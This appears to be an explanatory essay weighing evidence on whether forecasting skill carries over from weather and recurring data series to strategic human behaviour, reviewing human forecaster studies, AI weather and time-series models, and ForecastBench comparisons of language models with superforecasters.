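The US National Weather Service began adding probabilities of rain to its public forecasts in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programs that weather forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. The forecaster in Brier's 1950 paper was much too confident about rain. Years of routine practice may explain the improvement, although one forecaster is a weak basis for comparison.

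Even this skill didn't fully carry over to a slightly different question about rain. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The area's probability can't be lower than any gauge's, and it should often be higher, because a shower can miss a gauge. But out of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the area a lower probability than the highest they gave any gauge on 59, the same probability on 685, and a higher one on only 26. Rounding explains some of the ties, since the forecasters mostly had to choose multiples of 10%, but it can't explain the 59 occasions when the area's probability was lower than a gauge's.

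Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, also found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. The forecasters beat an operational forecasting model but only matched a linear regression, a formula that adds up several measurements with a fixed weight for each. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. If weather forecasters' scores are almost the same, ranking them by those scores is of little help in finding people who will be good at forecasting strikes.

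Kahneman and Klein report that the highly educated and experienced experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political and economic forecasts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this result to the task itself. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known.

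Their argument would hold even if nobody tried to outguess anyone else, because chance events such as the sex of an embryo would still make history unpredictable. Weather has a similar limit. The best available forecast of rain in St. Louis on a particular day five years from now is the long-run average for that date. Comparing tomorrow's rain with politics years ahead therefore exaggerates the difference in predictability between weather and human behavior.

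### Feedback or strategy?

Weather forecasters and Tetlock's experts differ in how far ahead they look, how soon they learn the result, how often they get to try again, and whether the people they are predicting respond to each other. Other cases help to separate these differences:

| Task | Strategic? | Practice with quick results | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain | No | Plenty | High |
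| Hail | No | Less | Lower |
| Bridge and poker | Yes | Plenty | High |
| Politics years ahead | Yes | Little | No better than newspaper readers |

Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as games in which players can develop real skill, even though opponents try to mislead each other. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren found that professional bridge players were well calibrated about their own game. But part of their skill is knowing the odds of the cards, which don't react to anyone, so their calibration doesn't prove that they read their opponents well. Skill at chess doesn't prove this either, because a master can choose a strong move without predicting the reply.

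Forecasters predict hail less well than routine temperature and rain, even though hail doesn't react to forecasts either. They see hail less often, and it may also be harder to predict however much they practice.

These cases suggest that predictability and practice account for much of the contrast between weather forecasters and political experts. Strategic behavior probably makes forecasting harder partly by reducing both. Opponents change their habits when someone starts to exploit them, and a union leader may face only a few major disputes in a career. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes, but an experimenter could measure that by having people predict sequences of heads and tails, some from a machine with a fixed pattern and some from a human opponent, with the same number of rounds and equally quick feedback.

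### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next large project gave forecasters shorter questions and regular scores. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, some of whose authors took part, five university groups could use any methods they liked to forecast hundreds of outcomes, and the group with the best Brier score won. Questions covered topics such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives another example, whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before May 10, 2014.

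The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, relied on volunteers. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, about 1,600 people took part in the first two years, and each had to forecast at least 25 questions and could update their forecasts as events unfolded. The project assigned them to different combinations of training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best performers together).

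In 2015 the project's researchers, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, be more open-minded, spend longer on questions, and update their forecasts more often. Forecasters who were trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams also tended to be more accurate. Participants who did well in one period tended to do well later, so their scores were not just luck.

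Most of these traits should help with forecasting any subject, although political knowledge is an exception. The training result is the most encouraging for transfer, because lessons in probability aren't tied to a particular subject.

However, consistency over time doesn't show that the same people did well across topics. Suppose that every year Ana has a Brier score of 0.10 on elections and 0.25 on bond yields, while Ben scores 0.25 on both. If half the questions are about each topic, Ana will beat Ben every year, with an average of 0.175 to his 0.25, even though she is no better at forecasting bonds. Only separate scores for each topic would reveal this. Also, the tournament's questions about missile launches and bond yields both depend on people's decisions, so even a high correlation between people's scores on the two wouldn't show that either skill goes with skill at forecasting rain.

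### Social scientists and societal trends

Knowing a lot about people in general doesn't necessarily help with forecasting them. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked teams of scientists to predict 12 monthly statistics for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each major party, and measures of racial and gender bias. The first tournament covered May 2020 to April 2021 and had 86 teams, each of which received the previous 39 months of data. A second tournament, with 120 teams and newer data, began six months later.

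The researchers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus changes resembling past ones) and a straight trend line. The scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 statistics in the first tournament and on five in the second. Their errors on polarization in the second tournament were about twice as large as the trend line's. In the first tournament, they had no overall advantage over 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on four of the statistics.

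These statistics are averages over very large numbers of people, more like electricity demand than a strike negotiation, so the poor results have little to do with opponents outguessing each other. The pandemic is a more likely cause, because the teams used data from 2017 to early 2020 to forecast a year in which daily life had changed abruptly. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

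Only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second. This is weak evidence against lasting forecasting skill, because each contest was for the best forecast of a single series over at most 12 months. A team that correctly guesses the direction of a trend will do well every month, so luck has a large effect on a year of results. The Good Judgment Project could reduce that effect by averaging over many unrelated events.

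In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the judges had. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians, who had diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. Because of this consistency, the formula almost always diagnosed new cases better than the clinician it was based on. Simple statistical methods seem to carry over between fields better than individual expertise does, at least where past data remain relevant.

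### Traders and other people's minds

Predicting prices in a market with insiders is a more direct test of skill at forecasting strategic behavior, because the prices depend on people who have inside information and want to profit from it. In *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) investigated whether people who predict prices well in such a market are good at theory of mind. They also tested participants' mathematical ability.

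They used recordings of an earlier experiment in which twenty people traded a stock that would pay between 0 and 50 cents. In some sessions, insiders knew the exact payout. In others, nobody did, and the best guess was 25 cents. If the price rises to 35 cents in a session with insiders, someone who knows the payout is high may be buying. Without insiders, nobody can infer anything about the payout from that price.

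Eighteen new participants watched replays of 13 sessions in a brain scanner. The offers appeared as circles that moved, grew and shrank (*Internet Appendix for 'Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"'*). Before each replay, the participants made a blind bet on the stock, so they had money at stake but no decisions to make while watching. When there were insiders, activity in the paracingulate cortex, a region often active in theory-of-mind tasks, increased more as the price moved away from 25 cents than when there were none. Regions associated with arithmetic and logical reasoning showed no such difference.

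Brain scans are weak evidence about what someone is thinking. Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty (2016), in *Perception of Intentionality in Investor Attitudes Towards Financial Risks*, point out that a part of the brain that is active when people think about others' intentions is also active when they track a hidden cause behind random outcomes, even if the cause isn't a person. At the time, researchers had not found a clear separation between the two kinds of inference. If the brain handles both in the same way, that would be a reason to expect some transfer between forecasting people and forecasting nature.

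The more useful experiment took place outside the scanner. The replay stopped every five seconds, and participants guessed whether the price five seconds later would be higher, lower or the same. They also took three other tests:

- In the Heider test, they watched a film in which a large triangle seems to bully a small one until a circle intervenes. Every five seconds, they predicted whether the triangles would move closer together or farther apart.
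- In the eye gaze test, they looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling.
- The last was a test of mathematics and logic of a kind that financial firms use.

Skill at forecasting prices had a correlation of 0.35 with scores on the Heider test and 0.30 with scores on the eye gaze test (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was not correlated with scores on the mathematics test. Bossaerts and colleagues report that a 2009 study by Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel found a similar pattern in the number-guessing game, where success was associated with theory of mind but not with mathematical skill.

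These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that the Heider score accounts for about 12% of the variation in price forecasting, and the eye gaze score for 9%. The eye gaze result was also only borderline significant (p = 0.05), so the true correlation could be close to zero. The Heider result is stronger but has another possible explanation, which doesn't apply to the eye gaze test. Both the Heider and price tasks involve watching shapes move on a screen and predicting their next five seconds of movement, so people who are good at following moving shapes might do well on both.

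Bruguier and colleagues also found that large price changes in these markets tended to follow other large changes. An observer might learn this pattern without thinking about the insiders. Because the participants came from Caltech and UCLA, their mathematics scores may have varied too little to reveal a relationship.

Later studies link theory of mind more strongly to forecasting prices than to making money. Bossaerts and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Brice Corgnet, Mark DeSantis and David Porter that confirmed the link with forecasting but found a weaker one with trading performance. How prone traders were to common errors about randomness, such as expecting a lucky streak to continue, predicted their trading success better. In *What Makes a Good Trader?* (2018), Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter argue that theory of mind helps traders judge how much information an order contains, while general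 reasoning ability and the habit of checking one's first answer help them draw statistical conclusions and avoid biases.

Theory of mind can also mislead traders. In a 2013 experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants watched and traded in replays of markets where nobody had inside information and some prices rose far above the asset's value. During these bubbles, people with better eye gaze scores had stronger activity in the brain region associated with theory of mind. Bossaerts and colleagues link theory of mind to staying in a bubble that eventually crashes. A trader may correctly sense that others want to keep buying but fail to predict when they will stop.

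Angrisani, Cipriani and Guarino (2022), in *Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits*, studied 56 professional traders and portfolio managers in London. They traded an asset in groups of eight for ten periods. The asset paid a dividend of either 50 or 150 each period, and each trader received a private clue about that period's dividend. Six of the eight clues were right, so the group's combined clues were enough to work out the dividend. The traders then played a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess, and took tests of reasoning and personality.

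Traders who guessed lower numbers, which suggests they reasoned more steps ahead, earned more. A guess ten points lower went with earnings about 4% higher. Traders at level 4 or above in level-k reasoning earned 31% more than level-0 traders, although only five people were at level 0. Traders' scores on tests of cognitive ability didn't predict their earnings. Among students, however, cognitive ability went with higher profits and strategic reasoning mattered little. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that cognitive ability matters less among professionals because they chose this work and have experience in it. If so, general ability may help beginners with a strategic task, while further success depends on something more specific.

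The eye gaze test doesn't seem to measure that something. Thirty-six of the traders took the test later, and those with higher scores had tended to guess lower numbers. But the correlation between their scores and their earnings was only 0.18, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). With so few people, the study could have missed a correlation as large as the 0.30 that Bruguier and colleagues found.

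The traders who reasoned further ahead earned more by selling at higher prices than they paid, but they didn't collect more in dividends. Angrisani and colleagues conclude that strategic sophistication helps traders outwit the crowd rather than forecast what the asset is worth. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating skill at forecasting people from skill at forecasting an impersonal process, since the dividends were random and didn't depend on what anyone did. But dividend income is a crude measure of forecasting, because it depends on how many units a trader holds. A better test would have scored the traders on explicit forecasts of both dividends and prices.

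## How well AI predicts weather and other recurring series

The AI systems that forecast weather best can't try to forecast a strike, as a human weather forecaster could, because their only input is data about the atmosphere. Time-series models, by contrast, can continue almost any sequence of numbers, and language models will try to answer any question put into words.

### How a learned weather model works

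For decades, the best weather forecasts came from supercomputers that started with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solved the physical equations of fluid motion and heat to predict what would happen next. A learned weather model replaces those equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model represents the atmosphere with 84 variables at points about 28 km apart all over the world. These variables are six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 levels, plus six more at the surface. The model takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It then uses that prediction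 as an input for the next step, and sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

A single run gives only one possible future. To produce probabilities, the model adds randomness at each step and repeats the forecast at least 50 times. If 35 of 50 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a city, the forecast probability is 70%. Rare events require more runs, because an event with a 1% chance will be missing from all 50 runs about 60% of the time. With 1,000 runs, it will appear about ten times. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), one run takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and the company now produces 1,000 runs for each storm.

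Alet and colleagues trained the model on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The global data are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so models trained on them alone predict storms that are too weak. As with the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected training score by reporting the true probabilities.

AI hurricane models still depend on physics indirectly. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says the AI models were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models.

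### From GenCast to the 2026 hurricane season

Google DeepMind published an earlier learned model, GenCast, in 2024. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere over several passes. WeatherNext Cyclones needs only one pass per step, which makes it eight times faster. Alet and colleagues compared both with the leading physics-based system, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on storms from 2023 and 2024:

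| Model | Average error in a storm's position, five days ahead | Improvement over the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 370 km | – |
| GenCast | 335 km | 9% |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km | 38% |

The new model is as accurate about 5 days ahead as the physics-based ensemble is about 3.75 days ahead, which gives about 30 hours of extra warning. For each test year, the researchers trained the model only on data from earlier years, so it couldn't have memorized the storms.

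Three days ahead, WeatherNext Cyclones' wind speed forecasts were on average 3.75 knots closer to the actual speed than those of a US regional model designed for hurricanes. It also did better at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Of all the cases in which a model predicted rapid intensification or it happened, WeatherNext Cyclones was right in up to 50%, compared with just under 30% for the best earlier models.

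The model has also done well on live forecasts. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, compares it with the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to September 6, 2026. The model's predictions of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate five days ahead. On wind speed, it only matched the official forecasts, and the most accurate method blended several models and corrected their biases.

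The center began using AI models in June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's to some of its blended guidance in 2026, so the comparison was between AI and forecasters who had already seen AI predictions. The forecasters also accept some loss of accuracy to keep the official forecast steady, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes sharply every six hours. Google DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had the smallest errors overall but varied widely from one to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

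Skill at forecasting a storm's path doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting its strength. According to WPLG Local 10, the European Centre's own AI model was very good at forecasting paths in 2025, but its wind-speed forecasts were worse than quoting the historical average. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storms. The European Centre's correction cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it has not yet been proven over a full season of live forecasts. Even within hurricane forecasting, researchers had to do extra work to extend a model's skill from path to strength.

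### Chaos and opponents limit forecasts differently

The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its current state grow into large ones later (the "butterfly effect"). *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours, much as they do in physics-based models. At one doubling every 35 hours, a small enough error would grow almost 800-fold in two weeks. Growth slows after about day eight, as the errors approach the size of the weather's normal variation.

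Halving the initial error in a weather forecast extends its useful range by the time the error takes to double, about a day and a half. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further improvement in measurement adds less time. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total could never exceed eight days, however good the measurements became. Lorenz's work led to the common view that detailed weather forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks.

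*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that view. It used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts remained skillful for at least 33 days. But the adjustments relied on later weather data, which a live forecaster doesn't have. They also helped a second AI model less, which suggests that they partly compensated for flaws in the first.

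Opponents limit forecasts in a different way. In matching pennies, a forecaster can't predict even the next move if the opponent randomizes evenly, and better measurements don't help. Other strategic choices are predictable much more than two weeks ahead. If a union has signed a three-year agreement not to strike, and breaking it would be expensive, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the union won't strike next year.

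Publishing a forecasting method can also make people harder to predict. If an employer released its model of how a union bargains, the union could use it to plan a more convincing bluff. By contrast, Google DeepMind's release of the code and trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones won't make hurricanes harder to predict.

### One model for many series

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on a large and varied collection of number series and then applied to new ones. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains that the model forecasts a new series from that series' history, without changing its own parameters. It continues a sequence of numbers much as a language model continues a text. This can work because many series have similar shapes. Electricity demand and bicycle rentals, for instance, both have daily and weekly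 cycles.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six of these models, including Chronos-2, on Polish electricity demand and on vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction. They chose recent data that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One of their baselines was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The other baseline below is the average of the recent past. The figures are percentage errors:

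| Series and period forecast | Chronos-2 | ARIMA | Recent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, next 12 hours | 3.9% | 14% | 13% |
| Traffic, next 10 seconds | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Traffic, next 30 minutes | 28% | Over 65% | Over 35% |

The advantage on electricity is large, but the baselines are weak. An average of the recent past does not capture the difference between day and night. A simple method that repeats the value from the same hour a day or a week earlier would be harder to beat. The foundation models did no better than a random walk at predicting the next day's value of a US stock index.

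*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting methods live on ten datasets in June 2026, so the outcomes didn't exist when the models made their forecasts. It compared every method with every other, including a baseline that repeats the last seasonal cycle, and counted how often each one won. On one standard measure of error, the best foundation model, TimesFM, won 79% of its comparisons, against 41% for ARIMA and 27% for the seasonal baseline. But another foundation model, Toto, won only 12%. On probability forecasts, Moirai won 88% while TimesFM won 26%, slightly less than ARIMA. Most of the foundation models beat the simple methods, but a month of data is too little to settle which is best, and the rankings changed from week to week.

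These models work best on series with strong, regular cycles and have trouble with sudden changes. In examples that Wen and colleagues plotted, several models underestimated a sharp rise in air pollution, and all the models they highlighted reacted too slowly when the flow of the Potomac River dropped. Moirai, which made the best probability forecasts overall, did poorly on weather, air quality and ocean data. Chen and Wang point out that a model can take recent history into account without capturing how the underlying process is changing.

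Some models are also badly overconfident. Michael and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain 80% of outcomes, leaving 20% outside. When TimesFM forecast 30 minutes of traffic, 93% of outcomes fell outside its ranges. On the same traffic data, Chronos-2 and another model, TiRex, had between 14% and 26% of outcomes fall outside, however far ahead they forecast.

Forecasting models can fail to use helpful information from a second series. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a random series along with a copy that ran ahead in time and so revealed the next values. With the copy, Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a baseline that repeats the last value.

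The same thing happened on the Delaware River, where changes in water level take about 14 hours to travel between two gauges 100 miles apart, so the upstream gauge gives early warning of the level downstream. Adding the upstream readings reduced the error of a tiny 840-parameter model by 24%, but reduced Chronos-2's by only 6%. The tiny model had been much worse than Chronos-2 without those readings, and adding them only let it match Chronos-2, even though the tiny model was trained on this river.

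Extra training taught Chronos-2 to use such clues in artificial series, reducing its errors by 17% to 24%. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it on all their test patterns together, it improved only slightly and still used the clues poorly.

### What these models can't take in

WeatherNext Cyclones has no input that could represent a voter or a negotiator. Researchers could train a similar network on other data, but that would be a different model. The success of WeatherNext Cyclones shows that a learned model can forecast a physical process very well when it has decades of detailed records, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model can predict what a union will do.

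A time-series foundation model has more flexible inputs. It could take the number of strikes in each of the past 200 months and forecast next month's total, which might be useful to an insurer. But it couldn't process the text of an employer's final offer or a report that the union has just emptied its strike fund. Forecasting a particular strike depends on this kind of outside information, and the river experiment shows that even when such information is numerical, it can have little effect on such a model's forecasts.

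### Language models and specialist forecasts

A language model can be given both the weather question and the strike question. When it can search the web, its best approach to most weather questions is to find a specialist forecast and turn it into an answer, which takes some judgment. Suppose Abbeville is 14°C today and the forecast for next week is 15.5°C, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3°C. The forecast is half a standard deviation above today's temperature, so the chance that next week will be warmer is about 69%. A language model that found this forecast but answered 95% would be overconfident.

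The evidence on how well language models do this is indirect. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, gave them two weeks of weather readings, with or without text that a search agent had collected about the place and its weather. The models then had to choose which of three ways the weather would change over the next three days. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Their accuracy was:

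| Language model | Readings only | Readings and text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 38% | 63% |

These gains are unlikely to come from text that accidentally revealed the outcome. Specialists checked 500 cases from across the benchmark and found such leaks in only eight, mostly in questions about electricity.

Tan and colleagues also compared five language models with time-series foundation models. The two types were about equally accurate at forecasting daily highs and lows three days ahead when both had only the readings. With the text, all five language models had errors 20% to 35% lower than Chronos-2's. On hourly forecasts over the same period, only Claude Opus 5 beat Chronos-2, and only with the text. The language models were no better at continuing a series of numbers, so their advantage came from reading the text.

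Text about a city's coming weather probably includes official forecasts, but the experiment only compared results with all of the text and with none of it, so it can't show how much the forecasts contributed. It also lacks the most useful baseline, the score a model would get by copying the official forecast. Without that score, it's impossible to tell whether the language models were more or less accurate than the official forecasts.

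Finding a good source, checking a question's exact terms and allowing for error should also help a language model forecast strikes. But there is rarely a specialist forecast for a union dispute as reliable as a weather agency's, so the model has to do more of the predicting itself.

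## The same AI forecasters on different kinds of question

ForecastBench tests the same AI systems on questions about French temperatures, share prices and wars, so it seems well suited to testing for transfer. It releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published data series, and half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The systems get a separate score for each half.

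The split between dataset and market questions doesn't match the split between natural regularities and strategic behavior, so the two scores don't measure those skills separately.

### What the two halves contain

The dataset questions come from five sources. The first records temperatures at French weather stations, and these are the only dataset questions about a process that clearly doesn't react to being predicted. The second tracks share prices, which depend on traders trying to outguess each other. The third counts riots, protests and battles, and the fourth tracks interest rates and other economic figures. The fifth is Wikipedia, which supplies questions such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record.

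The market questions are just as mixed. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives the example of whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, which depends on two governments and their armies. But another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

A better test would compare scores source by source. Murphy gives some of these for the note-keeping agent described earlier. It answered 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in the fall of 2025:

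| Source | Subject | Questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold (market) | Many topics | 44 | 90.7 |
| Wikipedia (dataset) | Vaccines, chess ratings, swimming records | 40 | 83.0 |
| DBnomics (dataset) | French temperatures | 40 | 60.8 |
| FRED (dataset) | Interest rates, exchange rates and other economic figures | 40 | 53.2 |
| Yahoo Finance (dataset) | Share prices | 40 | 49.6 |

Temperature questions rank in the middle, with questions about people both above and below them. The order mostly reflects how easy the questions were. Half of the Wikipedia questions asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within one to three months, and the answer was always no. The Manifold questions included the market's current probability, and fewer than one in five resolved yes. Share prices move almost at random, so the best score to expect on them is about 50.

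The temperature score isn't even the language model's. Murphy found that the model had trouble with seasonal data and handed these questions to a simple counting program. In one case, the average temperature at Mont-de-Marsan was 11.7°C on October 26, 2025, and the question was whether January 24 would be warmer. The program took all the past temperatures within ten days of January 24, about 270 of them, and calculated what share were above 11.7°C. (January 24 turned out colder.)

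The counting program alone scored 59.1 on the temperature questions. Cassi AI's forecasting system, Cassi, which was near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard, scored 51.0 on them, barely better than always forecasting 50%, but it scored 82.0 on the market questions. A system can evidently do well on market questions without having learned to check the usual temperatures for the time of year.

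That comparison provides much less evidence than 40 independent questions would. Temperatures at the French stations rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.93, and the questions covered only two starting dates and three waiting periods. The systems were in effect forecasting about six changes in French weather. ForecastBench publishes its questions, forecasts and outcomes, so a researcher could repeat the comparison over many more dates.

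### How much the forecaster adds

Overall, Murphy's agent had a Brier Index of 83.8 on market questions and 62.7 on dataset questions. Most of this gap comes from how often each kind of question resolved yes, so it isn't evidence of greater skill on market questions. One in eight market questions resolved yes, and a forecaster who knew that and answered 12.5% every time would have scored about 67. About 35% of dataset outcomes were yes, and a forecaster who knew that and always answered 35% would have scored about 52.

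| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability every time | 67 | 52 |
| Murphy's baseline | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 62.7 |

The agent gained 4.5 points over Murphy's baseline on dataset questions, which is very unlikely to be luck, and only 2.3 points on market questions, which could easily be luck. By this measure it seems better at dataset questions, but, as with Grok's scores, the baseline for those questions is much weaker. It is a historical frequency that gives every share price a 58% chance of rising, while the baseline for market questions is the market price.

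The comparison also depends on the scale. When the results are converted back to Brier scores, the agent's skill over the baseline is 23% on market questions and 20% on dataset questions, so the apparent advantage on dataset questions disappears. The market gain was also unstable, as the agent was 0.1 points worse than the price in the first round and 5.1 points better in the second. These results don't show that the agent is better at one type of question than the other.

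A method can help with one type of question and not the other. Murphy ran the agent with and without its running notes. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notes added 5.3 points on market questions and 0.7 on dataset questions. With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, they added 4.1 points on market questions and nothing on dataset questions. One possible reason is that notes make the agent more consistent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes, its forecasts for the same market question varied about a third as much from run to run.

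The notes didn't help OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, so the benefit doesn't carry over to every model either.

### Do the same forecasters do well on both?

If skill transfers across forecasters, those who do best on dataset questions should also tend to do best on market questions. The human results from 2024 fit this. Karger and colleagues gave 200 ForecastBench questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public and scored each group's median forecast:

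| Group | Brier score, dataset questions | Brier score, market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 |

The superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, but their advantage over the public was at least as large on dataset questions. This is some of the best evidence that whatever makes people good at forecasting politics also helps them with data series. But the advantage may partly reflect effort, since the superforecasters had nine days while the public answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey. The dataset questions also included conflicts and share prices, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters are better than the public at forecasting temperatures.

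The AI results from 2024 suggest the opposite. On a larger set of questions, Karger and colleagues gave language models the market price and asked them to reason step by step. Among the four best models, GPT-4o scored best on market questions (0.069, where lower is better) and worst on dataset questions (0.186), while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored worst on market questions (0.106) and best on dataset questions (0.162).

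This probably reflects the scoring more than the models' forecasting skill. Many market questions hadn't resolved, and the researchers scored those forecasts by how close they were to the market's latest price. A model that stayed near the price it had been given would score well even if it didn't understand the question.

By late 2025, the rankings on the two types of question agreed more closely. In the first of Murphy's two rounds, Murphy's agent came first, Cassi second and Grok 4.20 third on both types. Murphy's agent also came first on both in the second round. But most of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance, and three systems per round are far too few to measure a correlation.

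### The claim that AI has caught up

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

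The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in that direction about 41% of the time. The test didn't detect a difference, but the superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, and a sample that small could easily hide a real gap.

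AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. Cassi then became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the second result more significant because dataset questions suit systems that can look up a lot of data, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

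The order is weak evidence that people are harder to forecast than data series, because the gap was only about two months and both halves contain questions about people. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had projected the opposite order from existing trends, with AI catching up on market questions in March 2026 and on dataset questions in June. Their range for market questions was 2025 to 2028.

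A larger problem is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

### Objections from a company that sells forecasts

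Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected to the claim about a week later. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but some of its points are sound.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from 2024. It also notes that each question had about eight superforecasters, while Good Judgment's clients typically get at least 16, and that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although they do better in teams. "Largely alone" is only partly right. According to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters moved to a group stage about halfway through the nine days, in which they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. But they made their forecasts only once and couldn't update them as events unfolded.

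That earlier article raises a problem with the dataset questions in particular. AI developers now know exactly which data series the questions come from, so they can prepare for them. Murphy's counting program, for example, is a sensible way to forecast French temperatures, but a developer who builds one tool for each data source will raise the dataset score without making the language model better at forecasting anything else.

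Good Judgment also argues that many market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are the question about the warmest July and whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can start on both with a database. But a question with plenty of data can still involve strategy. Defenders study Messi and change how they play against him, whereas July's temperature doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

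### What a copied price would score

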